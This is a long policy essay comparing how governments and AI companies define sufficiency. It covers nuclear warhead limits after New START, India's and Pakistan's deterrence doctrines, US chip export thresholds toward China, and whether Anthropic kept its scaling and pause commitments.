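On 4 February Russia's foreign ministry said that neither side was bound by any obligations, but on 11 February the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits "only as long as" the United States did. The condition on this threshold is unusually clear, but no inspectors can check whether Russia complies, and the United States has made no matching promise. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said later in February that he knew of no such agreement. Any such deal would have run out in August.

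### What have the two countries deployed since?

There is little evidence that either has exceeded the old limits. In mid-February *State Department Official*, an article on the advocacy site Antiwar.com, reported no sign of increased deployments. The US Air Force said it was ready to put more warheads on its land-based missiles and make all 76 of its B-52 bombers nuclear-capable, but would do so only if ordered. Each of the 400 missiles still carried a single warhead, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

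Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) makes the main contrary claim, that the navy began putting more missiles on some submarines within days of the treaty's expiry. This is probably wrong, or refers to preparations. To comply with the treaty, the navy had disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. Congress provided $62 million to reopen them, but only for work after 1 March 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists expected the job to take at least several months and possibly years. In October Howard, a naval officer, still counted 20 working tubes per submarine.

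Extra warheads on missiles already in service would be much harder to detect, because a missile looks the same from outside with one warhead or three. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 to its submarines. Without inspections, the United States would have to rely on satellites and other intelligence to detect the added warheads.

If both countries have kept to the limits, it may be because they had no quick way to exceed them. Each planned its modernisation on the assumption that the limits would last. American submarines have to return to port to take on more warheads, and crews and equipment for the land-based missiles are scarce. Compliance in the first months after February 2026 is therefore little evidence of restraint. It will be better evidence once both countries have had time to exceed the limits.

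### Amato's 2,400 warheads

Amato thinks the United States should stop observing the limits because several nuclear-armed adversaries could act together or take advantage of each other's wars. He notes that few people in 2010 would have expected North Korean soldiers to fight for Russia in Ukraine. He agrees with Sullivan that the United States does not need to match Russia and China combined, and writes that China's growth alone should not determine the American posture.

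Many of his reasons concern flexibility. Land-based missiles are the fastest American weapons, so planners may need them against more targets than there are missiles. Some of these missiles cannot be fired at one country without flying over another. Bombers could be lost in the conventional phase of a war, and submarines spend part of their time in port. A force that looks large enough may therefore leave a president with only one or two ways to attack a given set of targets.

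Amato's total of 2,400 warheads includes 1,440 on submarines, 900 on land-based missiles and about 60 for bombers, each of which counts as one warhead. The next table compares his force with the current one and with two estimates of what existing missiles could carry. One estimate is from the Federation of American Scientists, which opposes a build-up, and the other is from the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which has long supported stronger nuclear forces.

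| Warheads on | Early 2026 | Amato's proposal | Possible load (Federation of American Scientists) | Possible load (National Institute for Public Policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 900 | Up to 800 | About 1,000 |
| Submarine missiles | About 970 | 1,440 | About 1,370–1,470 | About 1,626 |

For its submarine figure, the Federation adds 400 to 500 warheads to the current load, an increase it considers realistic. Filling every missile would add 800 to 900, but crews could then fire only fully loaded missiles, which would be a poor choice for a limited strike.

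Amato's proposal is thus close to the most that the United States could load without building new missiles. He reaches it by adding up plausible increases for each type of weapon, and does not publish a target list that requires 2,400. That is understandable, because the real calculation is classified, but his figure resembles McNamara's percentages for assured destruction, which matched what the planned force could already do. Other advocates want much more. *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal of 2050* (Peters 2025), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposes about 4,625 deployed weapons by 2050.

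### Reif's case for waiting

Reif, a former Pentagon official now at RAND, accepts that the 1,550-warhead figure is open to change but doubts that the United States needs more yet. If the 2013 review was right that a third of the permitted force was not needed against Russia, about 500 warheads are available for China.

Whether 500 warheads are enough depends on what the United States wants to do with them. Attacking 300 silos would take 300 warheads at one per silo or 600 at two, not counting those needed for mobile missiles, submarines and bomber bases. If the aim is only to inflict intolerable damage on China while fighting Russia, 500 should be ample by almost any Cold War standard. Reif identifies as a central question whether the United States must be able to limit damage from both rivals at once, or from one while threatening the other with a lesser but still intolerable punishment.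 Amato describes his own force as able to target the nuclear forces of either country and deter the other, which is closer to the second task. On the 2013 figures, the existing force might already be able to do that, at least if it had to destroy Russia's forces rather than China's.

The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear arms control and disarmament after New START* goes further and states that the 2013 conclusion still holds despite China's expansion. That claim is too confident, because the review took place before China built its silos and outsiders cannot see which targets the review covered.

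Reif also expects Russia and China to respond to an American increase. If Russia loaded another 600 or 700 warheads onto its existing missiles, the United States would have no new missiles to target, since it already aims at those. But each missile that survived an American strike would do more damage, which could cancel the benefit of the American increase. Russia has tied its own restraint to American restraint, so an American increase would also give it a reason to build.

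Amato's plan would also shrink the reserve that the United States keeps partly in case a type of missile or warhead develops a fault. It would take about 970 warheads from a reserve of roughly 1,930, several hundred of which are due for retirement by 2030. A fault is a real possibility because the country is replacing nearly all its missiles, submarines and bombers over the coming decades, with long delays. Reif points out that the United States could instead load the reserve during a crisis.

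Amato has a good answer to that last suggestion: loading submarines takes many months, and a crisis may not last that long. Crews could load bombers within days or weeks, but bombers are the weapons most likely to be lost in conventional fighting. Reif acknowledges the lead-time problem. The new Columbia-class submarines will make it worse, because 12 of them with 16 tubes each will replace 14 Ohio-class boats. Howard calculates that the fleet will lose 43 per cent of its tubes, going from 336 to 192. Measured against the 280 tubes in use today, the loss is 31 per cent.

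On present evidence, Reif has the stronger case for 2026. China has perhaps 600 warheads, some of its silos may be empty, and the extra American warheads would come from a reserve that may be needed for something else. Amato's argument about lead time is a reason to prepare, for instance by reopening submarine tubes, and Reif also wants the United States to hedge. Reif says the case for holding steady gets stronger if China levels off at 1,000 warheads, but an increase could become necessary if China reaches or exceeds the high end of projections. No American government has stated a rule of this kind. If one did, China would know that stopping at 1,000 might persuade the United States not to add warheads.

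### The Shenzhen summit

Reif wanted arms control talks to begin at once. He argued that a build-up would provide little leverage, because new missiles and submarines beyond current plans would take a decade and decades of American superiority had not persuaded China to negotiate. For most of 2026 there were no talks that could test his argument. In October Putin said he was ready to return to negotiations, but Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there was no bilateral dialogue, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026).

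Trump, Putin and Xi held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. Trump had insisted on making nuclear arms control a central topic, but the summit ended without a major deal (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, Axios). The leaders repeated an old formula that nobody can win a nuclear war and no country should ever start one. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. Their declaration did not mention negotiating a three-way treaty, according to CNA's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the decisions.

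Xi made the most practical proposal, which was for regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis. Reif had suggested discussing such topics with China first and asking about the size of its arsenal later. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)). By early December, none of the three had accepted a new limit or said what would be enough.

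### India's credible minimum

India and Pakistan each tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. India told its rivals from the start that its minimum deterrent might grow. A draft doctrine of August 1999 called the minimum a dynamic concept that would depend on the strategic environment and on technology, and Jaswant Singh, then foreign minister, said later that year that it could not be a fixed quantity. The official doctrine, published in January 2003, promises a "credible minimum deterrent", no first use of nuclear weapons, and massive retaliation if an enemy uses them first.

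SIPRI estimated that India had 30 to 40 warheads at the beginning of 2003 and 180 in January 2025, almost exactly the 182 that Pran Pahwa had proposed. To attack all 182 with two warheads each, China would need 364. It had fewer than that in 2019 but has enough now.

The danger is smaller than it looks from the totals. China would have to use more than half its arsenal on India while still facing the United States, and many of its newest missiles have ranges suited to American targets. China also may not know where India's missile submarines and mobile launchers are, so it cannot simply assign two warheads to each. India has worked on better weapons as well as more of them. The Agni-V missile, first tested in 2012, can reach all of China, and in March 2024 India tested a version with several independently aimed warheads.

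SIPRI estimates that India added about eight warheads a year in the 2010s. From 2020 to 2025 it added six a year, while China added 56. If India were reacting strongly to Chinese numbers, its stockpile should have grown faster after 2020. Indian officials may really size their force by the damage it must do, as Kanwal recommended, or India may have been unable to produce plutonium any faster. India's response may also be delayed, since new reactors and missiles take years to build. Analysts infer these numbers largely from plutonium production and the number of launchers, so small differences in the yearly rate are unreliable.

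### Pakistan's full spectrum deterrence

Pakistan adopted similar language after its tests and was equally clear that the minimum could change. In October 1999 three prominent former officials, Agha Shahi, Zulfiqar Ali Khan and Abdul Sattar, wrote in a Pakistani newspaper that the minimum could not be a fixed number. They argued that without an agreement on mutual restraint, Pakistan would have to adjust its arsenal to the dangers of pre-emption and interception. In the force-size formula, pre-emption would lower s and interception would lower p.

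India's gains can worry Pakistan even when India has China in mind. Indian planners may set aside most of their warheads for China, but Pakistani planners have no guarantee of that. The United States also worried Pakistan by agreeing to supply India with civilian nuclear technology. In 2006, Pakistan's National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, warned that the deal would free other Indian reactors to make weapons material. It promised to meet the requirements of credible minimum deterrence regardless.

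Pakistan made the larger change in response to India's army. Indian forces took weeks to mobilise during a crisis in 2001–02, and Indian officers then developed a plan, often called Cold Start, for quick, limited attacks into Pakistan. Pakistan doubted that threatening Indian cities would deter a shallow incursion. In April 2011 it tested the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, intended for use against advancing troops. In September 2013 its National Command Authority endorsed "full spectrum deterrence", which aims to deter all aggression, from a border incursion to a nuclear attack.

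Pakistani officials say that this remains within credible minimum deterrence, but the task is clearly bigger. Suppose that 20 warheads must reach Indian cities, that half of Pakistan's force would survive and that 80 per cent of the survivors would work. Pakistan then needs 50 warheads. Analysts usually describe Cold Start as using eight large battle groups. If Pakistan also wants four warheads to reach each group, the number that must arrive rises from 20 to 52, and the force it needs rises from 50 to 130. India would have caused this increase without adding any nuclear weapons. Tanks and soldiers also move, so Pakistan would have to place short-range missiles near the front, where an Indian advance could overrun them.

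Pakistan thus redefined its threshold but kept the old name. Its stockpile grew from 30–50 warheads in early 2003 to about 160 in 2020. It has since risen to only about 170, although India's stockpile overtook Pakistan's in SIPRI's estimates in 2024. Pakistan may have decided that this is enough, or it may have run short of money or weapons material. Its officials have not announced a stopping point, and the estimates don't show which explanation is correct.

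Pakistani officials also say that their nuclear weapons are meant only for India, and this part of the declaration is easier to test. The Shaheen-III missile, with a range of 2,750 kilometres, can already reach all of India, including the Andaman and Nicobar Islands in the Bay of Bengal. In December 2024 Jon Finer, the US deputy national security adviser, said that Pakistan was developing missiles that could eventually strike the United States, and Washington imposed sanctions on the state agency behind the programme. Pakistan rejected the accusation. But if it tests an intercontinental missile, foreign governments will be able to measure the flight, and Pakistan will find it hard to explain why a minimum deterrent against India needs that range.

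## Have governments said how much AI is enough?

In the clearest government statement about a sufficient lead in technology, the United States abandoned its earlier standard. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a September 2022 speech that American export controls had followed a "sliding scale", under which the country needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. According to the White House transcript, he said this no longer suited the strategic environment and the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips.

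Sullivan had dropped the threshold of a two-generation lead without setting a new one. A country can check whether it is two generations ahead and stop worrying if it is, but it can never be sure that its lead is as large as possible.

### The sliding scale

War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* explains that the United States prohibited exports for Chinese military use but accepted that China's commercial technology would improve. For the most advanced commercial products, it tried to stay roughly two generations ahead. A generation in chipmaking is a new manufacturing process that fits smaller transistors onto a chip, and one has usually arrived about every two years, so this was a ratio threshold measured in time instead of ships.

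In January 2002 the US president raised the performance limit for computers sold to countries such as China, India and Russia from 85,000 to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second. In *Export Controls* (2002), the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called for a more thorough analysis to justify such changes.

In 2002 the GAO found that the export agencies' stated practice was to keep a two-generation lead over China, but no regulation included that standard or specified how advanced a chipmaking machine China could buy. The agencies also had not recently assessed how such sales affected national security. In the same report, the GAO estimated that China's lag in chip manufacturing had shrunk from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less. In 2008 it put China one generation behind. The United States had therefore missed its own standard long before Sullivan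 renounced it, and the agencies had rejected the GAO's advice to reassess and document the policy.

### What gain by China did officials cite?

Sullivan described a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership" and willing to spend almost without limit, but he did not point to a new Chinese chip or compare the two countries' levels. He also argued that computing had become a "force multiplier" that speeds up progress in other fields, including weapons. If that is right, a two-generation lead protects the leader less than it used to, even if the rival has not gained at all.

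Kevin Wolf, a former export control official, gave Schneider and Zhang (2022) a similar explanation in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, attributing the change to Chinese policies such as acquiring commercial technology to modernise the armed forces. William Reinsch, a trade specialist, complained in CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag* that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American companies, which fund new research partly with export revenue.

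The new controls followed three weeks later, on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, the machines and software for making them, and help from American engineers. Wolf noted that most uses of these products were commercial. Older controls had usually required a closer link between a product and a weapon.

### Performance limits on chips

An export limit caps what a rival may buy, so it indicates how much computing power a government thinks the rival can safely have. The American rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, rated its A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992.

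The 2022 rule restricted chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections and selling the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. A year later the Commerce Department closed that gap by replacing the connection speed test with performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP was just below the lowest new limit that applied to it.

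| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Restricted in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
| B200 (a Blackwell chip) | 36,000 | Not for sale |

Rhodium Group's *All In* interpreted the 2023 revision as a warning to companies not to design powerful chips for China, because the rules would be tightened to cover them. This was consistent with Sullivan's aim, since any chip that complied with the limit but still helped China substantially gave officials a reason to lower it. In December 2024 officials added the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on to the controls, to delay China's development of advanced AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and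 Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A January 2025 rule went further and capped the number of chips many other countries could import, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

### DeepSeek's model and the H20

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models then on sale. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. DeepSeek reported that it had trained the underlying model on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had adapted to comply with the 2022 US export limit.

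Some people concluded that the limit had been too generous if a Chinese company could nearly match the frontier with chips the United States had considered safe to sell. Others concluded that controlling chips might not preserve much of a lead if the company could do this with so few of them. DeepSeek's chief executive supported the first view when, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* points out, he publicly named American chip controls as the main constraint on China's AI development.

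The American administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April, which cost the company billions of dollars, then let sales resume within months (Fortune (2025)). It did not say with either decision how large a lead the United States needed.

### Is a lag enough?

The sliding-scale reasoning returned in November 2025, though not under that name. Trump said that only the United States would have the most advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in a year or two, once they were "two, three, four down their chip stack" (Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips*).

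On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best. He said the decision would keep America's lead in AI. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the detailed rule, which allows officials to license chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limit just above products they had already decided to allow.

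The rule also limits shipments of any such chip to China to half the number shipped to American customers. For that one product, the United States would keep a superiority of at least 100 per cent, well above the 60 per cent that Churchill wanted in battleships. But the bureau's stated aim is only that China's advanced computing capability should not exceed America's in a way that harms American security, and a very small lead could meet that aim.

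Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the H200 decision effectively ended the policy of keeping the largest possible lead. His main objection was that a lag in each chip does not guarantee a lag in total computing power, because a developer can connect many older chips. Judged by TPP alone, about 2.3 H200s equal one B200, so 230,000 of them would match 100,000 B200s. The larger cluster would need more electricity and networking, making it less efficient but still usable. Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* predicted that even with H200s, China would remain behind in building the largest training clusters but would be able to offer computing power for running finished models.

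Another of the administration's reasons for the sale was competition from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. A rival's gain became an argument for selling, since an embargo achieves less once the rival can make its own chips. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that bans push Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers and speed up the innovation they are meant to slow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* disputes the premise. It compares Huawei's and Nvidia's published chip performance and estimated production, and finds Huawei falling further behind.

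Beijing's behaviour fits ITIF's account better. In September 2025, soon after Washington had allowed sales of the H20 again, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia products. Days after the H200 announcement, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said "they're rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025)). But demand continued. By May 2026 Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The licensing policy therefore held sales down, even if companies inflated some requests and never completed some approved sales.

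### The tightening of November and December 2026

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. Estimates of the share of their AI computing power that came from such rentals in 2026 range from a fifth to nearly a third. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). That is the maximum output of about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Commerce Department had approved direct sales of about 57 times as many comparable chips, 43,000, to Baidu alone.

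The timing suggests that scandal mattered as well as Chinese progress. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. The company rented computing power to Chinese customers, and investigators suspected it of diverting chips. But by July lawmakers were already moving to add three bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Congressional leaders agreed in early December to include them, though none had yet become law. One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland).

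On 20 November Bessent called the H200 the agreed threshold for sales to China and said he expected no change (ABC Color's *Bessent mantiene los H200 de Nvidia como límite para las exportaciones* (2026)). The declared limit no longer rose as Nvidia released better chips. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips when Trump approved it, and two generations behind within a year, when Nvidia was selling Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Under Bessent's reasoning of 2025, Blackwell would soon have become eligible. A limit fixed to a named chip instead becomes stricter every time the frontier advances.

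The United States has therefore only partly returned to a declared sufficient lead. Officials again accept that China may have older chips, and specify which ones. They have not said that a two-generation lead is enough, or what they would do if Huawei caught up with the H200. Nvidia has stopped shipping that chip anyway. Smuggling also makes the real lead smaller than the official one. Gregory Allen, a technology analyst who once worked on AI at the Pentagon, says in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips have reached China.

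### National compute targets

Other governments have announced how much computing power they want at home. These figures are minimums, and most concern the capacity available to researchers and new companies.

| | First figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | At least 20 times the existing public AI capacity by 2030 (January 2025) | 420 AI exaflops by 2030 (July 2025) |
| European Union | Four "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each (February 2025) | Up to five (April 2025) |
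| India | At least 10,000 chips (March 2024) | About 18,700 (January 2025), then more than 34,000 (May 2025) |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Britain's two figures describe the same target, since its existing capacity was about 21 exaflops. The government explained the twentyfold increase mainly by the computing power that future AI work would need. Budget decisions can change such plans. In August 2024 a new British government shelved its predecessor's £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, then revived the project the following June.

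The European Commission referred more directly to rivals, saying that Europe had less data centre capacity than the United States and China. India's government made the most specific comparison, and it was quick to use a rival's success as a benchmark. Days after DeepSeek released R1, the government announced that its 18,700 chips were about nine times as many as DeepSeek had used and two-thirds as many as ChatGPT had. Many Indian companies would share those chips, whereas each rival's chips were for a single model, so the figures are weak evidence of whether India could match either.

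A floor of this kind can also become outdated even as a government meets it. If the computing power used to train frontier models tripled every year, it would grow 243-fold in five years. A country that increased its capacity twentyfold over the same period would fall further behind.

### Why AI resists a task threshold

The best-known national goals for AI are to be ahead of other countries. China's 2017 development plan aims for the country to lead the world by 2030. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative" to win the race. The paper also cites a congressional advisory commission that proposed a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. That proposal does specify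 a level of capability, but the aim is to reach it first. None of these goals defines the point at which a government could safely let its rival continue.

A task threshold, like assured destruction, would need a unit and a purpose. AI has several competing units. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance but faster memory, which made it good at running finished models and poor at training new ones. Whether China was far behind therefore depended on which of these it wanted to do. AI also has many purposes. The same chips can train a chatbot, help design a missile or recommend videos, and the November rule exempts commercial recommendation systems for that reason. A military planner could decide how much AI is enough to find a submarine, but that number could not be used to work out how much an economy needs.

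It is also unclear what a lead achieves. The argument for a very large lead is that advanced AI could provide a decisive strategic advantage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, define as enough superiority for "complete world domination". On this view, capable AI systems would do AI research, the improved systems would do it faster, and the leader would convert its technological advantage into military power, so even a lead of months could be decisive.

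The value of a months-long lead depends on how strongly AI speeds up its own development. Suppose capability x grows according to dx/dt = x^q, with the leader starting at 1 and the follower at 0.9. The larger q is, the more existing capability accelerates further progress.

| Feedback | Leader's advantage at the start | When the leader reaches 10 | When the leader reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (q = 0.5) | 11% | 3% | 1% |
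| Proportional (q = 1) | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Strong (q = 2) | 11% | 111% | 1,111% |

In all three cases, the follower reaches each level about a tenth of a time unit after the leader. The same lag can therefore be trivial or overwhelming, which is a serious problem for any standard stated in months or generations. Nobody knows the right value of q, and it may change as AI takes over more of the research. The model also assumes that neither side can copy the other, but Chinese developers can narrow a gap through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

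Even a twelvefold advantage in capability might not let one state dominate another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would give complete control over the losers. Nuclear weapons are one reason for doubt. In the force-size formula, an AI lead removes a rival's deterrent only if it greatly lowers the share of warheads that survive an attack or get past defences. To do either, the leader would need not only better software but also sensors, interceptors and weapons, which take time to build.

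A lead can matter a great deal without being decisive. Michael Horowitz, another Council on Foreign Relations expert, expects competition for AI markets to last for many years but thinks military competition could peak sooner. Many American military leaders believe China wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, and an 18-month lag could affect the outcome of a war that year even if China later caught up. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, Chris Miller says the American industry owes much of its success to privileged access to chips. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told Global Times in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that the gap between the best models could last for some time, but that China might do as well or better at making useful AI affordable.

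The evidence for these smaller benefits is better than the evidence for a decisive advantage, which depends on AI systems that do not yet exist. But governments may still act on the stronger claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state has a reason to go to war if it believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. A government that declared that only such an advantage would be enough would be telling its rivals that it would not be satisfied until they could no longer resist it.

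## Do AI developers keep their stated limits when rivals advance?

Governments have rarely said how large a lead in AI would be enough, but companies that build frontier models have said more about their own limits. Some have claimed that a position near the frontier is enough, and some have described how much compute they need. Several have promised not to train or release certain models until they have adequate safeguards. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose.

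### Is it enough to be near the frontier?

In a March 2023 essay on its safety views, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime. Anthropic said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

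This limit was roughly a ratio threshold of one, since Anthropic could match what its rivals had released but not surpass it. Such a limit constrains only a company that could overtake the others. It probably constrained Anthropic in 2022, when the company held back a chatbot months before ChatGPT created a mass market for them.

However, Anthropic predicted in a fundraising document for investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch up, TechCrunch reported in April 2023. If so, a company slightly behind the leader could not expect to stay close for long.

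Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, and critics accused the company of breaking a promise not to push the frontier of AI capability. The largest version scored 50.4 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 35.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4. However, the comparison used the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and Anthropic acknowledged that a newer version had done better on some tests. Claude 3 may therefore have only matched the best existing models.

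It is also unclear what Anthropic had promised. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Ruben Bloom of the online forum LessWrong, who says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company "commits to not push the frontier". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, concedes that most of the evidence for this promise is private. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic may never have strictly promised it, but objects that the company knew people were making career decisions on that understanding and did not correct them. By early 2026 he considered Claude models clearly the frontier.

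Anthropic's recent statements about position do not fit together well. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that in October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included among his complaints about the company its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". A month later its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can still influence others by example when it is not leading, though "not quite as powerfully". As an example, he said that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice.

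Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an admission that Anthropic could pursue its strategy from second or joint first place. Amodei did not go quite that far, because he did not estimate how much influence Anthropic would lose. But some evidence suggests the loss would be tolerable. Anthropic published its main safety policy in September 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of Claude, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies by May 2024.

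### Has any developer said it has enough compute?

No leading developer appears to have named an amount of compute at which it would stop buying. The closest statements are about efficiency. In January 2026 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told CNBC that the company tried to do more with less and had competed with a fraction of its rivals' compute. She compared Anthropic's spending with its competitors' but did not set a limit on it. The company had already arranged to use up to a million Google chips, build $50 billion of data centres and buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. By October, Calvin's list included compute deals worth $500 billion.

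In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its efficient R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that compute was more important than ever to the company's mission. Later that year he put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was now telling investors it planned to spend roughly $600 billion by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but the lower one followed doubts about whether revenue could support the spending, and no rival had cut back first.

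Rivalry cannot explain all of this buying, because companies also need chips to serve paying customers. But long contracts make it more expensive for a company to keep a promise to stop training new models. If Anthropic spread its $500 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay almost $1 billion a week, whether or not it was training a new model.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic made its most explicit promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities (Anthropic, 2023). The company promised to pause training or delay release if its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to protect them.

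Anthropic's policy included a margin for error. The company would test a model every time its effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. It aimed to design tests that gave a warning when a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that passed the warning point just after one test could grow at most fourfold before the next, so it would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

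In a footnote, Anthropic also rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models could make its own acceptable, saying it wanted to prevent a "race to the bottom." It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state whose reckless development was about to cause a global catastrophe, and said it would loosen its rules only after consulting governments. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

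Anthropic presented these promises as firm. Its submission to the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

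By then Anthropic had widened the exception for rivals. The second version of its policy, from October 2024, covered any frontier developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If the rival's conduct posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

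### Did the promise change anything?

Anthropic never paused under the policy. In May 2025 it could no longer show that its newest model would give little help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon, so it applied the third level of safeguards, ASL-3. These include classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic (2026), which announced a new version of the policy, said the company had been able to apply these safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost.

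Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy probably constrained the company in a limited way. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who later led the policy's revision, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without a very similar policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that the work needed help from busy teams across the company, some of which had other priorities or doubted the danger, and that a written requirement settled those disputes. He was less sure that the result justified the effort.

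Anthropic also narrowed the requirement in the month it had to meet it. Its change on 14 May 2025 meant it no longer had to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a protected model. It argued that an employee who stole a model would add little to the danger, since the main concern was many users gaining access without safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows how easily a company can change a standard that it writes and enforces itself.

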